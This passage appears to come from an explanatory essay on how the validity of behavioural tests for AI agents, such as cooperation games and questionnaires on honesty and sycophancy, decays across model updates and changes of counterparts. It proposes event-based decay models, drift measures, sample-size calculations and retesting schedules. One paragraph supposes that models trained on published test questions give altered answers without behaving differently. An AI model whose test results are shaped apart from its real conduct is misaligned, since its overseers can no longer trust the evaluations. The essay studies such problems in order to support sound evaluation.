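| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. When the earlier answers were no longer in the conversation, the models behaved differently and the correlation vanished. The correlation for honesty was much more stable. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped answers under settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. General personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing in either kind of session.

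Validity can fall from .47 to −.07 in this way without any time passing. A company that validated its test within one conversation and then checked it against six months of deployment could easily mistake this effect for validity decay. The initial validation should therefore use separate sessions, as deployment will.

Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each of these correlations within a single model, across 54 combinations of settings and prompt wording, and then averaged over the models. A high correlation means that settings which make a model report more honesty also make it act more honestly. It doesn't show whether the model that reports the most honesty is the most honest of the 11, which a company choosing among models would want to know.

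Games, which measure behaviour directly, look more promising. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open models play six cooperation games. They then gave teams of agents running on each model a shared budget to analyse data and write a scientific report. In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, and everyone fails if either of two groups produces too little. Models that drew more from the pool later wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports. In another game, everyone's payoff depends on the player who makes the least effort. Greater effort in that game predicted reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality.

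The associations remained after Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size and several ability scores, but they are less certain than the 3,473 experimental conditions suggest. A model's game scores are the same in every condition, so there are really only 41 cases, and the equation predicts the results from eleven characteristics of each model. It has no term for other differences between models, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. The criterion was also the quality of a report, not whether the agents kept their agreements.

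Still, a game is quick enough to repeat often. All six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run of the scientific project.

### Which clock to use

A decay rate needs a unit, and days are the obvious choice. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes three ways in which a result can be distant from the system someone wants to apply it to:

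- Calendar distance is the number of days that have passed.
- Generational distance is the number and size of the model releases since the test.
- System distance covers changes around the model, such as its tools, memory, reasoning effort and routing.

He audited 40 AI model studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and the middle half of these ages ranged from 75 to 478 days. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Seven studies specified the exact model version, and only three had clearly rerun any tests on a successor.

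These figures measure only how old the evidence was in calendar time, not how wrong it had become. Iacono does not estimate a decay rate and uses "half-lives" only as a metaphor. He also chose the studies for variety rather than at random. He argues that claims age at different speeds. A ranking of current models may be out of date after one release, while a finding about how students come to trust a chatbot may last for years.

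Evidence from successive open models suggests that days are a poor unit for measuring this decay. Across the four model families in *The Moving Target*, benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance. Two versions of Yi that came out at about the same time differed by an average of 8.9 points, while two versions of Mistral about five months apart differed by 3.8. Across all eight steps between generations, the correlation between the months elapsed and the average change in score is only about .04.

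Eight steps are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the later of the two Yi versions was also a larger model. But someone going only by the number of days elapsed would have expected no difference between the two versions.

The families' ranks hardly persisted either. From one generation to the next, the order of two families on a benchmark reversed in 55 percent of cases, about as often as it would by chance. With only four families, this is weak evidence about how ranks behave in general.

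For a cooperation test, it is more useful to count the events that could change the result than to count the days since the test. These events are updates to the model, changes to its scaffold and replacements among its counterparts. Elapsed time is a fallback for changes that nobody announces.

### A study that can tell the causes apart

A researcher could test a group of agents on the cooperation game in January, April and July, and record how often each agent keeps its agreements in deployment in those months and in October. This design crosses test dates with deployment dates, as Dahlke and colleagues did with students' tests and grades. Unlike a single test, it can show whether the predictor, the criterion, both or neither changes over time.

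The next table illustrates them with invented correlations, ignoring measurement error. Every case starts with a validity of .40 in January.

| What changed by July | January test with July test | January test with July behaviour | July test with July behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | .40 | .40 |
| Behaviour in deployment only | 1.00 | .20 | .20 |
| Test scores only | .50 | .40 | .20 |
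| Both, because the models' dispositions changed | .50 | .20 | .40 |

As with employees, repeating the test helps only if the dispositions have changed. If only behaviour has changed, perhaps because suppliers have switched to more aggressive agents, the company needs a test that includes such agents.

Test scores can change even when behaviour does not. For example, a provider might train its models on the published test questions, which would alter their answers without affecting how they treat suppliers. The old scores would then predict behaviour better than the new ones, so retesting every quarter would make a company's predictions worse.

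To compare test dates at all, the researcher needs anchor items, questions that stay exactly the same each time. Keeping them private makes it less likely that models will learn them. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying AI systems safely, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh set. It also defines a simple measure of drift:

$$D = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

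Here *g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* of the system produces for request *x*, such as answering or refusing. *D* is the probability that the next version produces a different type.

This measure can detect changes that don't affect the average score. If a model cooperates in 80 of 100 scenarios both before and after an update, but 10 scenarios have switched in each direction, its score is unchanged and *D* is .20. However, *D* can be large even when the model hasn't changed. A model that cooperates with a probability of .80 in every scenario will give different answers in about 32 percent of them across two runs (2 × .80 × .20). Researchers therefore need a same-model null test, like Kaplan's, to measure how large *D* is without an update.

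The researcher also has to log every known change to the model and its scaffold. Huang recommends recording the model's name, the dates of data collection and some reference behaviours. Iacono's longer list includes the access route, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort and tools.

Published scores are rarely good enough to reconstruct this history. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases. A difference between one laboratory's January score and another's July score could easily come from differences in how they ran the test.

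The counterparts need sampling too, and one approach is to use two panels. The researcher freezes the first in January and draws the second afresh for each test from the agents that companies are using at the time. Suppose an agent cooperates 80 percent of the time with both panels in January. In July, it cooperates 78 percent of the time with the frozen panel and 60 percent with the current one. The 2-point fall with the frozen panel must come from the agent itself or from noise, and the other 18 points of the fall with the current panel come from the change in counterparts. The frozen panel should consist of open models that the researcher runs locally, since a provider could change a hosted model without notice.

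### A decay model that counts events

With such a log, a researcher could express validity as a function of events instead of days. The simplest version multiplies the initial validity by one factor for each update to the models and another for each turnover of their counterparts:

$$v = v_0\, m^{u}\, c^{k}$$

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the initial validity, *u* is the number of model updates and *k* is the number of counterpart turnovers. The factor *m* is the share of validity that remains after each update, and *c* is the share that remains after each turnover. A turnover needs a fixed definition, such as the replacement of a quarter of the suppliers' agents.

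In an example with invented numbers, validity starts at .40, each update leaves 90 percent of it, and each turnover leaves 85 percent. After three updates and four turnovers, validity is .40 × .90³ × .85⁴ = .15.

| | No turnovers | Two turnovers | Four turnovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | .40 | .29 | .21 |
| One update | .36 | .26 | .19 |
| Three updates | .29 | .21 | .15 |

The same factors imply different monthly rates of decline in markets that change at different speeds, so a company in one market can't use the monthly rate from the other. If the three updates and four turnovers all happen within six months, validity falls by an average of about 15 percent a month. In a market with one update and one turnover in the same period, it falls by about 4 percent a month.

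Multiplication is reasonable if each event reorders the agents in a way unrelated to the test and to earlier events. The model is then the validity recursion with *g* = 0, except that it counts events instead of years. This assumption can fail in several ways.

Validity may have a floor, as in the trait-state model. Suppose .25 of the initial .40 comes from tendencies that survive every update and turnover, and only the remaining .15 decays. Validity after the same seven events would then be .31, rather than the .15 it would be if all of it decayed.

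One event can also undo another. When a provider reverses an update, validity should return to its original level, but the formula multiplies it by .90 twice. The formula would have counted the temporary change in Opus 5's judgments as two events.

Some events affect validity only in combination. An update that makes an agent harsher towards defectors has no effect while every supplier cooperates. If half the suppliers then start defecting, the update and the turnover together could reduce validity far more than the product of their separate effects would predict. A change in counterparts can even make validity negative, as in the earlier example of five agents with fixed response rules, and a product of positive factors is never negative.

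Finally, some updates change scores more than others. In *The Moving Target*, the average change in score ranged from 3.7 points for one step between Mistral generations to 11.7 points for one between Qwen generations. Using a single factor for all updates would understate the effect of some and overstate the effect of others.

Even if the formula is right, it may be impossible to estimate the two factors separately. If the company and its suppliers all switch models after every major release, updates and turnovers always happen together. Researchers could then estimate that each pair of events leaves about 77 percent of the validity (.90 × .85), but not how much of the loss came from each event. To separate the two, they would need some agents that stay fixed while their counterparts change, and others that change while their counterparts stay fixed.

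### How many models a study needs

The number of models is a more serious obstacle. The standard error of a correlation is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{n - 1}}$$

With 20 independent models and a correlation of .40, the standard error is about .19. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.05 to .72, so the study could not show whether the test is useful or worthless. Reducing the standard error to .05 would take more than 280 models. Contreras estimates that about 50 are needed just for an 80 percent chance of confirming that a correlation of .40 is above zero.

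Related models carry less information than independent ones, because they often share training data and methods. Suppose the 20 models come from five families of four, and that models in the same family correlate .70 with one another on both the test and the behaviour. By a common approximation, the effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{20}{1 + (4 - 1)(.70 \times .70)} \approx 8$$

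The standard error rises to about .32. The larger existing samples have the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues' 41 models came from 12 families, and 12 of the 25 models in Contreras's study came from four developers. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) describes its sample of 56 models as large by current standards but small for studying individual differences. Only 10 of those models were proprietary.

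Asking each model more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models in the study. A study with 20 perfectly measured models would still have a standard error of about .19.

Measuring decay is harder than measuring validity, because the researcher has to compare two correlations. The correlations are not independent if the same test scores predict the same models' behaviour in month one and again in month six. An unusual mix of models will tend to push both up or both down, so the difference between them is more precise than it would be with two separate groups. In 1980 the psychologist James Steiger published a test that takes account of this:

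$$z = (z_1 - z_2)\sqrt{\frac{n - 3}{2 - 2c}}$$

Here *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the two correlations after Fisher's transformation, which makes their sampling errors roughly normal. The term *c* is the correlation between those errors:

$$c = \frac{r_{12}(1 - 2\bar{r}^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{r}^2(1 - 2\bar{r}^2 - r_{12}^2)}{(1 - \bar{r}^2)^2}$$

In this formula, *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between early and late behaviour, and *r̄* is the average of the two validities.

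Suppose validity falls from .40 to .15, as in the invented example, and early and late behaviour correlate at .60. Then *c* is about .57. With 20 models, *z* is 1.22, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Treating the correlations as independent would lower *z* to 0.79. The researcher would need about 90 independent models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this fall.

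Contreras used Steiger's test to compare how closely models' self-descriptions matched ratings by AI judges and by people. On a scale of how well models adapt to and engage with users, self-descriptions correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings and only .18 with people's. With 25 models, the difference was barely significant (*p* = .04), and this was one uncorrected test. Still, a decay study that used AI judges to score later behaviour could find validity that human observers would not confirm.

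Estimating the effect of a single update is nearly impossible. If one update lowers validity from .40 to .36, and behaviour before and after it correlates .90, detecting the change would take more than 800 independent models. A researcher could pool many updates and many dispositions, but would have to assume that validity decays in roughly the same way across all of them. For now, the event model is better suited to working out the consequences of an assumed decay rate than to estimating one.

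A company that has deployed a single agent has an easier problem, because it can check whether that agent still cooperates 80 percent of the time without estimating a validity coefficient. With 1,000 independent interactions, the standard error of that percentage is only about 1.3 points. The company can therefore notice a fall in its agent's cooperation long before anyone could show that the test had lost validity across models.

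### Fixed dates or triggers

The company also has to decide when to repeat the test. It could retest on fixed dates, or whenever something relevant changes.

Using triggers to decide when to retest concentrates effort when changes are most likely. Iacono suggests retesting when a major successor appears in the same model family, the tested model is retired, or tools or routing change materially, with a prearranged review date as another option. *The Moving Target* supports a new test for each materially new release, but offers no basis for a universal schedule of a set number of months. For a cooperation test, a company should also watch for changes in its counterparts, such as a supplier announcing a new agent or a rise in broken agreements in the company's own records.

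A company that knows its agent's response rule doesn't need a new test when only the mix of counterparts changes, but it does need one when it encounters a type of counterpart that the old test didn't include.

Triggers miss changes that nobody announces. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Either a silent change in the service or ordinary variation between runs could explain this. Liu's conflicting GPT-4o results are similarly ambiguous. Huang's evidence is stronger, and a company that waited for an announcement would have missed the changes in Sonnet 4.6.

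If tests run on a fixed monthly schedule, a lasting change goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, even if every test run after the change detects it. A change that lasts only a week has about a 23 percent chance of coinciding with a test. Weekly tests would catch nearly all of these short changes, but running the full test every week may be too expensive.

As a compromise, the company can run a small set of scenarios often. Iacono proposes a "sentinel" subset of the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline or safety-critical ones. Nobody has yet established whether results on such a subset predict those of a full test.

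The size of the subset limits how small a change the check can detect. Suppose an agent normally cooperates in 80 percent of scenarios, and the company runs 50 independent ones each week and raises an alarm if the agent cooperates in 34 or fewer. If cooperation falls to 60 percent, a single check has about a 90 percent chance of raising the alarm. If it falls to 75 percent, the chance is only about 16 percent. An unchanged agent would also set off one or two false alarms a year, so the company should repeat the check before it acts.

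A sensible rule is therefore to run the small check every week, and the full test after any known change to the model, scaffold or types of counterpart, after any confirmed alarm, and at fixed intervals even if nothing seems to have happened. The more harm an unnoticed change could do, the shorter those intervals should be. An agent that drafts offers for a person to approve can be tested less often than one that signs contracts by itself.
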